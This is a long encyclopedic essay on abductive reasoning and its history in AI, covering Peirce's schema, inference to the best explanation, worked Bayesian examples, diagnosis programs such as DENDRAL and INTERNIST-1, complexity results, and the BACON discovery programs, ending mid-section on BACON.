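# Abductive reasoning in machines and whether it lets AI find original solutions to new problems

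## Abduction, deduction and induction

Abduction, or abductive reasoning, is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would, if true, explain it. A physician reasons this way when going from a patient's symptoms to a possible disease, as does someone who finds the lawn wet in the morning and supposes that it rained overnight. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named abduction and added it to two kinds of inference that logicians already knew, deduction and induction. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true, and induction generalises from a sample.

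Abduction interests AI researchers largely because Peirce claimed that it is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. If he was right, a machine that finds an original solution to a new problem must either reason abductively or get its ideas without inference, such as by blind trial. Researchers have tried to program abduction into computers since the 1960s, first for diagnosis and lately with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. They have not always meant the same thing by "abduction". *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, found that some researchers ask a model to invent an explanation while others ask it only to pick one from a list, and it traces this inconsistency back to Peirce himself.

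### Rule, case and result

Peirce's best-known statement of the inference dates from 1903 and appears in his *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. It has three steps:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The fact has to be surprising because people don't look for explanations of what they already expected. The conclusion is deliberately weak, giving only a reason to suspect A, not to believe it. Peirce granted that logical rules constrain abduction very little and that its conclusion is only a conjecture, but he still counted it as logical inference because it has a definite form.

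An older illustration by Peirce, from 1878, shows more clearly how abduction (which he then called "hypothesis") differs from deduction and induction. A man enters a room and finds several bags of beans and, on a table, a handful of white beans. He searches the bags, finds that one holds only white beans, and guesses that the handful came from it. Peirce used three sentences (a rule, a case and a result) and got the three kinds of inference by changing which one is the conclusion.

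| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: these beans came from this bag. | Result: these beans are white. |
| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag. Result: these beans are white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: these beans are white. | Case: these beans came from this bag. |

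If the deduction's premises are true, its conclusion must be true. The induction can still be wrong because the next bean from the bag may be black, and the abduction can be wrong because the handful may have come from somewhere other than this bag. The man has not seen any beans leave any bag, so in the abduction he infers an event quite unlike what he observed. Peirce made this the mark of abduction. Induction extends observed facts to similar cases that nobody has examined, while abduction infers a cause from its effect. Peirce used a story to show that abduction doesn't require sampling. On landing at a Turkish port, he met a man on horseback, surrounded by four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. Peirce inferred that the man was the governor of the province because he could think of nobody else who would receive such an honour.

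The line between induction and abduction is less clear than it looks in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) distinguishes them by what the reasoner appeals to. Someone who knows that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and concludes that the Flemish student Louise does, is using induction, because the conclusion relies only on a frequency. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may conclude that all elephants are grey because this would best explain those observations, which is abduction from the same sort of data. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated induction as a special case of abduction.

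The distinction between induction and abduction matters because most scientific hypotheses concern things and processes that do not appear in the evidence, so extrapolating from the evidence cannot produce them. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) pointed out that an astronomer who sees red-shifted light from one star can use a principle of "More of the Same" to predict that another star's light will be red-shifted, but not to conclude that the first star is receding from the earth, because she has not observed recession. Lipton called the step to such a conclusion "vertical". In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce had likewise ranked abduction and induction above deduction, which he called "of small account" beside them, though he added that nobody could understand them without it.

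### Why an explanation can fail

Abduction is invalid when judged as deduction. If it rained, the lawn is wet, but a wet lawn does not prove that it rained, because someone may have run a sprinkler. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, describe this form of inference as preserving prudence rather than truth. It gives the reasoner a candidate explanation worth exploring, and the mistake is to treat that explanation as proven.

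Another weakness of abduction is that new information can undermine a conclusion even when every premise behind it stays true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship in a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the natural explanation is that they have made up. But suppose the observer learns that they were once business partners and still have financial matters to settle. That now explains the jogging at least as well. In deduction, adding a premise never stops a conclusion from following. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and both abduction and induction lack it.

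Peirce therefore meant abduction to be used together with deduction and induction. In *Pragmatism*, also from 1903, he held that a hypothesis is worth entertaining only if it explains the facts and can be tested by experiment. Abduction proposes the hypothesis, deduction derives what else should be true if it is correct, and induction compares those consequences with experience.

The discovery of Neptune is an example of abduction. Early in the nineteenth century, Uranus was found to stray from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. One possible explanation was that the theory was wrong, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that there was an eighth planet. Astronomers soon observed Neptune.

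### Having the idea and judging it

Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the schema doesn't introduce one. The hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* accepts this objection, which seems hard to refute.

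Frankfurt considered whether abduction might filter hypotheses rather than invent them, letting through only those that deserve a test. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact, so the filter would be of little use. This argument is weaker, since making a fact "a matter of course" may require a satisfactory explanation, not just a hypothesis that implies the fact, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would provide one. Still, even with this repair, Peirce's schema contains no procedure for finding A, so a machine that used it to test hypotheses would need another way to generate them.

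Harman's 1965 paper shifted attention to how hypotheses are judged. He used the term "inference to the best explanation" for concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis would. Peirce had never required the hypothesis to be the best. As Salimi and colleagues note, Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, scope and freedom from ad hoc assumptions as things that make an explanation better, but declined to define them exactly. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* reads him as describing warranted abduction, in which the reasoner has to rule out the rival hypotheses, and raises the possibility that in typical cases nobody can rule out all of them.

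On Lipton's account, people first produce a limited set of plausible hypotheses and then choose the best of them. He noted that "best" could mean the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, or the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be likely without being lovely. To say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct but explains next to nothing. If inference to the best explanation meant inference to the likeliest, it would be trivial, because it would not explain how people judge which explanation is likeliest. Lipton therefore defended the bolder claim that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

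Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital with two maternity wards. Semmelweis considered many causes, including epidemic influences in the district, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. But almost all the women who fell ill were in the first ward, and none of these causes differed between the wards. The wards did differ in that medical students came to the first straight from performing autopsies. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women and had them disinfect their hands. His hypothesis then explained a second contrast, between the ward before and after this change. A critic can reply that the contrasts were enough to identify the cause, since John Stuart Mill's method of difference would select the same one without considering the loveliness of the explanation. Lipton admitted that this puts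 his view in a delicate position. The more closely the marks of a good explanation match those of a well-supported hypothesis, the easier it is to say that the latter actually guided the inference.

Researchers who study language models now tend to follow Lipton's division. Salimi and colleagues call its two parts hypothesis generation (producing candidate explanations) and hypothesis selection (comparing them and choosing the best supported). They use "abduction" to mean both together.

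The Italian philosopher Lorenzo Magnani drew a similar but separate distinction between selective and creative abduction, and Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, built a classification around it in 2008. Selective abduction picks an explanation from candidates already available. Creative abduction introduces a concept, entity or law that was not among them. Routine diagnosis is selective, even when the physician has to think hard to find the right disease. She generates a hypothesis in the sense that it comes to her mind, but the disease was already in the textbook. J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays was creative. The rays carried negative charge, and electric and magnetic forces bent them as they would negatively charged bodies. Thomson saw "no escape" from the conclusion that the rays consisted of charged particles of matter, which physicists came to know as electrons. Neptune is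 near the border between the two kinds, because Adams and Leverrier added a planet that nobody had listed but needed no new concept to do so. Schurz complained that philosophers had written mostly about selective abduction, although science cannot do without the creative kind.

### A worked case

Probability theory makes the business of selection exact, at a price. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* once someone has learned the evidence *e*:

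P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

P(*h*), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(*e* | *h*), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The result on the left is the posterior. P(*e*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, which must exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

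Floridi and colleagues, who deny that language models do any real abduction, illustrate human abduction with a missing laptop. The version here is simplified and uses invented numbers. The owner comes home and finds the laptop gone. Hypothesis A is that a burglar got in, which is improbable on any given day (0.01), though a burglar would very likely take a laptop (0.9). Hypothesis B is that a friend with a key visited. The friend visits on one day in five (0.2) and borrows the laptop on one visit in ten (0.1). A third row covers everything else, including a forgetful owner and causes that nobody has thought of.

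| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a burglar | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 0.20 |
| B: a friend | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.45 |
| Something not listed | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.0158 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0448 | 1.00 |

Burglary (A) comes closest to making the loss a matter of course, and its probability rises twentyfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. Peirce's cautious conclusion, that there is reason to suspect A, is therefore sound. But B is still more probable, because it began twenty times as probable as A, and the loss is only nine times as likely under A as under B. If the friend now sends a message to apologise for borrowing the laptop, the probabilities in the other rows fall almost to zero. The owner then stops suspecting a burglar, but was not wrong to have considered one.

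Bayes' rule contains no term for explanation, and philosophers disagree about what that implies. Lipton held that Bayesian reasoning and inference to the best explanation are complementary, because people use explanatory considerations to arrive at the priors and likelihoods that the rule requires but does not supply. Bas van Fraassen, a persistent critic of inference to the best explanation, argued that a rule for weighing explanations is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule and exposes its followers to certain loss if it does not. If the rule departs from Bayes' rule, for example by giving good explanations extra probability, a bookmaker can offer a person who follows it a series of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss.

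Defenders reply that the risk of losing money to a bookmaker may be worth accepting for other benefits. In simulations by Igor Douven and others, rules with an explanatory bonus sometimes gave the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule did. (Douven may be partial, since he also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, where he finds van Fraassen's objections unconvincing.) Experiments on people have had mixed results. Douven and Jonah Schupbach found that explanatory considerations make people's probability estimates depart from Bayes' rule, and in a later analysis, participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate. But Tania Lombrozo found that in some situations people greatly overestimate the probability of the simpler explanation.

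### The best of a bad lot

Choosing well among the listed hypotheses does not account for the last row of the table. The friend is the most probable explanation on the list, but its probability is only 0.45. An owner who forgot the last row would divide by 0.029 instead of 0.0448 and overestimate that probability as 0.69.

Textbooks often state inference to the best explanation as a rule that, given the evidence and some candidate explanations, we should infer that the best candidate is true. Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this rule goes from a comparison between candidates to a conclusion that one of them is true. It is reliable only if the true explanation is usually among the candidates, which are only the ones people have managed to think of with the time and ingenuity they had. The best of them may be, in his phrase, "the best of a bad lot". Assuming that the true explanation is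 usually among them credits people with a natural gift for hitting on the right hypothesis, and van Fraassen saw no reason to believe in such a gift.

Mercury, like Uranus, did not move quite as astronomers expected, and in 1859 Leverrier proposed another unseen body to explain this, this time close to the sun. Astronomers searched for the planet, which they named Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the correct explanation in 1915. Nobody could have proposed it in 1859, because the concepts needed to state it did not yet exist.

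One reply is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true, so that the list must contain the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lipton with a proposal along these lines in 1993. The last row of the laptop table is such a catch-all. It makes no definite prediction, so nobody can say with any confidence how probable the evidence would be if it were true, and the figure of 0.02 in the table is little better than a guess. The posterior of the friend hypothesis depends heavily on this guess. It rises to 0.65 if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.002 and falls to 0.19 if that likelihood is 0.1.

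In his better reply, Lipton changed the rule: people should infer the best of the available competing explanations "when the best one is sufficiently good". Scientists sometimes decline to accept any of the hypotheses before them, and this rule can justify doing so. If "sufficiently good" means more probable than not, the laptop's owner should conclude nothing yet and keep looking. Lipton asked how good is good enough, and there is still no accepted answer. The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers preferred to weaken the conclusion to match the premise. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, he would infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are.

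Both amendments keep a reasoner from believing too much, but neither supplies the missing explanation. If Leverrier had followed Lipton's rule strictly, he might not have believed in Vulcan, but he would have been no closer to relativity. A reasoner choosing from a bad lot can only do better if it has better explanations to choose from, and that depends on its hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can express and consider. Van Fraassen had human scientists in mind, but his argument applies unchanged to machines.

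### What "original" can mean

Whether a candidate idea counts as new depends partly on whom it is new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden used the term psychological creativity for ideas that are new to the person who has them, and historical creativity for ideas that no one has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there is no largest prime number is creative in the psychological sense but not the historical one, because Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago.

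New ideas also differ in how they relate to what came before. Some combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone compares an atom to a solar system. Others come from exploring a space of ideas whose rules are fixed, such as a new theorem in ordinary geometry or a strong chess move that no one has played. Transformation is the most radical kind because it changes the rules of the space, allowing people to think things they could not have thought before. Geometers did this when they gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

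Boden's two questions have separate answers, so an idea can be original without transformation. Neptune was new to history, and Adams and Leverrier found it by exploring Newton's system without changing its rules. A student who reinvents negative numbers has transformed her own way of thinking, but her idea is not new to history. Even if a machine only combines or explores, it may therefore still find something original. It would be unable to reach only the kind of originality that Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit required.

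Originality is harder to judge in a machine trained on a large part of everything people have written than in Boden's schoolgirl, because an answer that astonishes the machine's user may have appeared decades ago in an obscure journal that was in the training data. For such a system, an original solution must be correct, not known to have been found before, and absent from the training data. The last condition is often hard to check because the companies that build the largest models seldom publish what they trained them on.

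## Diagnosis programs and the logic of explanation, 1960s to 1990s

For the first programs that reasoned from observations to explanations, researchers wrote down either the possible explanations or a procedure for listing them, so anyone could inspect the hypothesis space. These programs did not learn from a large body of text. One of the earliest was DENDRAL, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began at Stanford University in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules. Others diagnosed diseases. By the 1990s, logicians had precisely defined what such programs were searching for and shown how hard it can be to find.

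### From a spectrum to a molecule

A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, which break its molecules into fragments, and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The chemist uses the amount of each mass to infer how the atoms were joined in the original molecule. Lederberg, who was helping NASA look for life on Mars, wanted a way to identify compounds there that no catalogue contained. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, described the task of the DENDRAL program as finding the most plausible structure for a given spectrum, and called this "scientific induction". In Peirce's terms it is abduction, because the program infers a cause (the structure) from its effect (the spectrum).

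The theory of mass spectrometry runs only from cause to effect. It can predict roughly how a given molecule will break up, but no calculation turns a spectrum back into a molecule. DENDRAL therefore proposed structures and checked them. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, the project's own retrospective, divide the work into three stages:

1. Planning. Rules taken from expert chemists search the spectrum for signs that the molecule must contain certain groups of atoms, or cannot contain them.
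2. Generation. An algorithm lists every way of joining the atoms that obeys these constraints and the rules of chemical bonding, and lists each exactly once.
3. Testing. A program called PREDICTOR works out how each candidate would break up and so what spectrum it would produce. DENDRAL ranks the candidates by how closely their predicted spectra match the real one.

In a demonstration of the second stage, a chemist gave the generating program a compound's formula, C₁₂H₁₄O, and described some of its parts, including a ring of five carbon atoms with an oxygen atom attached and two double bonds between carbon atoms elsewhere. The chemist also ruled out some features, such as rings of three or four atoms. The program first treated the ring and each double bond as single units and found 18 ways to put the pieces together. The units could attach to their neighbours in more than one way, so expanding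 the ring gave 29 structures and expanding the double bonds gave 47.

For amino acids, PREDICTOR needed only a crude theory of fragmentation, which assumed that every breakable bond would break, one at a time. Other compounds needed stricter rules, for example that double bonds do not break and that no more than two hydrogen atoms move between fragments.

The DENDRAL project proved mathematically that its generating algorithm misses no possible structure, so the true structure had to be on the list if the formula and the constraints were right. This answered van Fraassen's worry about the best of a bad lot. When the project ran the constraints from about a dozen published papers through the program, it often found other structures that fitted them as well as the published one. Further experiments showed that the published structure was nevertheless correct in all but one case. Lindsay and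 colleagues suggest that the chemists may have relied on knowledge they had not reported or could not have expressed in the program's language.

The project also looked for a more efficient method than listing and testing candidates. The idea was to compare a candidate's predicted spectrum with the observed one and alter the candidate to shrink the difference. This failed because a very small change to a molecule can change its spectrum greatly, so the size and kind of the error were no use in deciding what to alter. Few chemists ever used DENDRAL. It helped most when a dozen to a hundred candidates remained. With fewer, a chemist could usually manage without it, and a list of a thousand left the problem almost unsolved.

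### Covering a patient's findings

Medical diagnosis is less tidy than chemistry because a patient can have several diseases at once and no algorithm generates the possible diseases from first principles. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) described a program that attempted diagnosis across the whole of internal medicine. Earlier programs had done well on narrow questions such as the causes of abdominal pain, but Miller and colleagues noted that nobody had managed to extend one to general use.

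A physician typed in the patient's findings, and INTERNIST-I scored diseases using three kinds of number, which Jack Myers explained in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly a finding suggested one disease rather than any other. The frequency measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. The import measured how badly a finding needed explaining, with a massively enlarged spleen rated 5 and loss of appetite rated 1. A disease gained points for the findings it would explain. It lost points for findings it usually caused but the patient lacked, and for findings it left unexplained. Once a disease was far enough ahead of its competitors, the program accepted it, set aside the findings it explained and scored the remaining diseases on the rest.

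INTERNIST-I built up its diagnosis one disease at a time and did not search for the smallest set of diseases that explained the findings. Miller and colleagues tested it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in the journal. Its creators judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

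*Diagnostic expert systems based on a set covering model* (Reggia, Nau and Wang, 1983) made explicit the search for the smallest set of disorders that explains a case. *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Peng and Reggia, 1986) set out the model's four parts: a set *D* of disorders, a set *M* of manifestations, a relation *C* that says which disorders can cause which manifestations, and the set *M*⁺ of manifestations the patient has. A group of disorders is a cover if together they can cause everything in *M*⁺. The preferred explanations are the covers with the fewest disorders.

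Suppose that a patient has a fever, a cough, a rash and joint pain, and that *D* contains six diseases with these (much simplified) effects:

| Disease | Fever | Cough | Rash | Joint pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | yes | yes | yes | |
| Rubella | yes | | yes | yes |
| Influenza | yes | yes | | |
| Bronchitis | | yes | | |
| Eczema | | | yes | |
| Osteoarthritis | | | | yes |

No single disease covers all four findings, but four pairs do: measles and osteoarthritis, measles and rubella, rubella and bronchitis, and rubella and influenza. These pairs are the model's explanations, and the physician needs more evidence to choose between them. Influenza, eczema and osteoarthritis together also cover the findings, and removing any one of them would leave a finding uncovered, but the model excludes this set because it contains three diseases rather than two.

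This preference can be a mistake. Each of the four pairs includes measles or rubella, which vaccination has made rare in many countries. To use invented figures, if one person in 100,000 has measles and one in ten has osteoarthritis, and the diseases are independent, the chance of having both is one in a million. If one in fifty has influenza and one in ten has eczema, the chance of having influenza, eczema and osteoarthritis is one in 5,000, or 200 times higher. This comparison ignores how reliably each disease produces its symptoms. Counting diseases is a reasonable substitute for probability only when the diseases are about equally rare. Peng and Reggia identified situations in which each of several criteria of simplicity is or is not appropriate.

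### Explanation as logic

The covering model can express only that one thing causes another. Abductive logic programming, which Antonis Kakas, Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni set out in 1992, can also express chains of rules and facts about the case in hand. An abductive logic program has three parts:

- a program *P*, which contains facts and if-then rules;
- a set *A* of abducible predicates, the statements that the system may assume without proof;
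- a set *IC* of integrity constraints, conditions that no explanation may violate.

An explanation of an observation *G* is a set Δ of assumptions from *A* such that *P* and Δ together imply *G*, satisfy *IC* and are consistent.

In the standard example, *P* contains two rules, that the grass is wet if it rained and that the grass is wet if the sprinkler was on, and one fact, that the sun was shining. The abducible predicates are "it rained" and "the sprinkler was on". The only constraint is that it cannot have rained while the sun was shining. To explain wet grass, the system works backwards through the rules and finds two candidate assumptions, rain and the sprinkler. Rain violates the constraint, so the sprinkler is the only explanation.

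Without the fact about the sun, both explanations would be acceptable, so adding that fact removed a conclusion, as in the case of Tim and Harry. The result also depends heavily on the person who writes the program. Rain sometimes falls in sunshine, and on such a day this program would exclude the true explanation. It could not produce dew as an explanation, because no rule includes it.

The same method works for scientific models. One program describes when the bacterium *E. coli* feeds on lactose, a sugar. Under its rules, the necessary genes are active if there is little glucose and much lactose, or if there is a medium amount of each. The amounts are abducible, and a constraint allows only one amount of each substance. Given the observation that the bacterium is feeding on lactose, the system produces both combinations as explanations, and choosing between them requires further evidence.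 Some robot scientists, machines that plan and run their own experiments, later used logical abduction to form hypotheses.

### The most probable explanation

Logic either allows an explanation or forbids it. The Bayesian networks that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s assign it a probability instead. In such a network each variable is a point, arrows run between variables (usually from causes to effects), and every variable has a table giving its probability for each state of the variables that point to it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the relevant entries:

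P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

The most probable explanation is the assignment of values to all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence.

Suppose it rains on one day in five and the sprinkler runs on one day in ten, independently of the rain. Either one always wets the grass, and nothing else does. The sun shines at some point on one rainy day in ten and on half the days without rain. Somebody finds the grass wet and then learns that the sun shone that day.

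| Explanation | Product, wet grass only | Probability | Product, wet grass and sun | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.018 | 0.30 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.040 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The most probable explanation changes from rain to the sprinkler, which agrees with the logic program. But the probability that it rained is still one in three, so a puddle in the road would fit this reasoner's conclusions better than the logic program's.

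The most probable explanation can mislead because it covers every variable in the network, while a question may concern only one of them. Suppose a patient has disease A with probability 0.4 and disease B with probability 0.6, and B comes in two equally common forms. If the network includes the forms as a variable, the complete explanations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the most probable one is A, although the patient more probably has B. A physician who only wants to know the disease should add the probabilities of B's two forms, but doing this for every irrelevant variable can take a great deal of computation.

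### How hard it is to find an explanation

Thirty possible hypotheses can be combined in about a billion ways, and 60 in about a billion billion. Bylander and colleagues, in *The computational complexity of abduction* (1991, book version 1994), asked when a program can avoid searching through all these combinations. They defined the best explanation as the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data, and proved that finding it is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

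A fast method works if the hypotheses never conflict or cancel one another's effects, and any explanation without unnecessary hypotheses will do. The program starts by assuming every hypothesis. If this leaves something unexplained, no explanation exists. Otherwise, it goes through the hypotheses once, dropping each one if the remaining ones still explain everything. If it goes down the table of six diseases in order, it drops measles and rubella, keeps influenza, drops bronchitis, and keeps eczema and osteoarthritis. These six checks produce an explanation, but not one with the fewest diseases. Finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard even in this simple setting.

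Bylander and colleagues identified three main sources of difficulty. One is the demand for the most plausible explanation. Another is cancellation, as when one disease raises a patient's blood pressure and a second lowers it. The third is incompatibility between hypotheses, which makes it hard to find any explanation at all. The puzzle called satisfiability shows why. It has many switches and a list of demands, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". Each switch can be represented by two incompatible hypotheses, that it is on and that it is off, and each demand by a finding that any of the settings it mentions would explain. Explaining all the findings then means setting the switches so that they meet every demand. Computer scientists already knew that satisfiability is NP-hard, so abduction with incompatible hypotheses must be too.

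Explanations in unrestricted logic are harder still to find. *Compilability of Abduction* points out that even verifying a proposed explanation requires two checks, that it is consistent with what is known and that it implies the observation. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1995 that deciding whether an explanation exists in full propositional logic is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. Roughly, this means the search would remain hard even for a machine that could do each check instantly. For Horn rules, which have the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*" or forbid a combination of statements, each check is quick but the search is still NP-complete. Selman and Levesque (1990), in *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, found that a program can generate some explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation includes a particular hypothesis is NP-hard. It may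 therefore be harder for a physician to decide whether a patient could have measles than to find one possible diagnosis.

*What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable* (Nordh and Zanuttini, 2008) later classified the cases systematically and found that abduction is essentially tractable only if the language cannot express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses. Almost any interesting problem needs both. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025) examines which of the hard cases an algorithm can at least solve faster than exhaustive search.

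These results describe the worst case and apply to people and machines alike, so they give no reason to think that people have a method that machines lack. In practice, people kept the problems small. DENDRAL's generator worked well with eight to ten pieces to combine, and it could handle a molecule of about 100 atoms only if a chemist had already grouped most of them into larger pieces.

### Hypothesis spaces written by hand

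A covering program cannot diagnose a disease that is missing from *D*, and a Bayesian network cannot identify a cause that has no node in the network. DENDRAL, by contrast, had a procedure for building candidates instead of a fixed list, so it could propose a molecule that no chemist had ever drawn, which in Boden's terms is exploration. It could not propose a new kind of chemical bond, and its early versions could not distinguish two molecules that differed only in their three-dimensional shape. All these programs did selective abduction, some of them very well, within spaces that people had defined.

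Defining the space took much of the effort. When Lederberg's group showed an early DENDRAL to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, he saw at once how stupid it was. Chemists in his laboratory then spent years telling the programmers what they knew, and Lindsay and colleagues estimated that encoding this knowledge took thousands of hours. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, did learn some fragmentation rules from molecules with known structures. Medical programs depended on their authors in the same way. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared QMR, the successor of INTERNIST-I, with three rivals on 105 difficult cases from real patients. For each program, the testers had to enter the cases in the vocabulary its developer provided. None of the four was best on every measure.

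Lindsay and colleagues thought their approach needed a generator, and noted that most fields lack one. They briefly considered a program that would generate hypotheses in any field by producing English sentences. They saw little promise in it because there are far too many grammatical sentences of even fifty words, and because the obvious ways of producing them use only grammar, while the information that could narrow the search is about what the sentences mean.

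## Discovery programs and robot scientists, 1976 to 2026

Diagnosis programs chose among explanations that people had supplied, but in the 1970s a few AI researchers wanted programs that would discover scientific laws and mathematical concepts. They worked from the theory of the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that scientific discovery is ordinary problem-solving. In his view, it is a search through possibilities guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but don't guarantee a solution. If he was right, discovery needs no special gift, and a computer with suitable heuristics can do it.

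### Kepler's third law in three steps

Simon's best-known evidence was BACON, a series of programs that he developed with Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw at Carnegie Mellon University. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, described heuristics that detect constant values and trends in data and define new terms from them. Three of these, slightly simplified, are enough to find Kepler's third law:

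- If a quantity has the same value in every row, state that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, compute their product.

Kepler's law relates a planet's distance from the sun (*D*) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (*P*). The researchers gave the first version of BACON the values of *D* and *P* below, and it computed the other columns.

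| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies it by *D*/*P*. The result, *D*³/*P*², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's law.

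The philosopher Albrecht Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that BACON's creators admitted contriving the figures for the imaginary planets to fit Kepler's third law exactly. BACON.3 worked with the six planets Kepler knew, using each planet's distance *D* and the rate *s* at which its angle around the sun changes. For Mercury, Earth and Saturn, *Ds* is 1.584, 0.986 and 0.319, while *D*²*s* is 0.613, 0.986 and 3.044. *Ds* falls as *D*²*s* rises, and their product, *D*³*s*², is about 0.97 for all six planets.

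In Peirce's terms this is induction, because the law only summarises the data. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, acknowledged that BACON.5 did not construct explanations such as the atomic theory. But it could introduce a property that nobody had measured. In one run, the program received only the names of three batteries and three wires, and the current that each pairing produced. With battery A, the wires carried currents of 3.48, 4.88 and 3.06. BACON.5 assigned these numbers to the wires as values of a new property. This was circular for battery A, since the values were just its currents, but with battery B every current was 1.144 times the wire's value, and with battery C 1.600 times. The new property was conductance, and the multipliers gave a measure of each battery's voltage.

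BACON.5 could find such a property in chemical data but could not explain it. It divided the weight of hydrogen used in making a compound by the compound's volume, and found that the results for water and ammonia were 2 and 3 times the same number, 0.0446. A chemist explains these multiples by supposing that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and an ammonia molecule three. BACON.5 stored the integers but had no concept of an atom.

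### Who chose the columns

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the hard part of Kepler's work was seeing which quantities mattered, and that BACON's creators had used hindsight to do this part for the program when they gave it two columns of numbers. Kepler himself had tried in 1596 to explain the distances of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and he published his third law only in 1619. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter also doubted that a separate module could prepare a representation in advance, because how people represent a situation depends on what they are thinking about it.

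BACON's treatment of refraction, the bending of light as it passes between substances, supports the objection. The law of refraction relates the sines of two angles. BACON.4 had no heuristic for finding sines, so its creators told it to examine them. BACON.5 instead received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, but Heeffer points out that their ratio is the sine.

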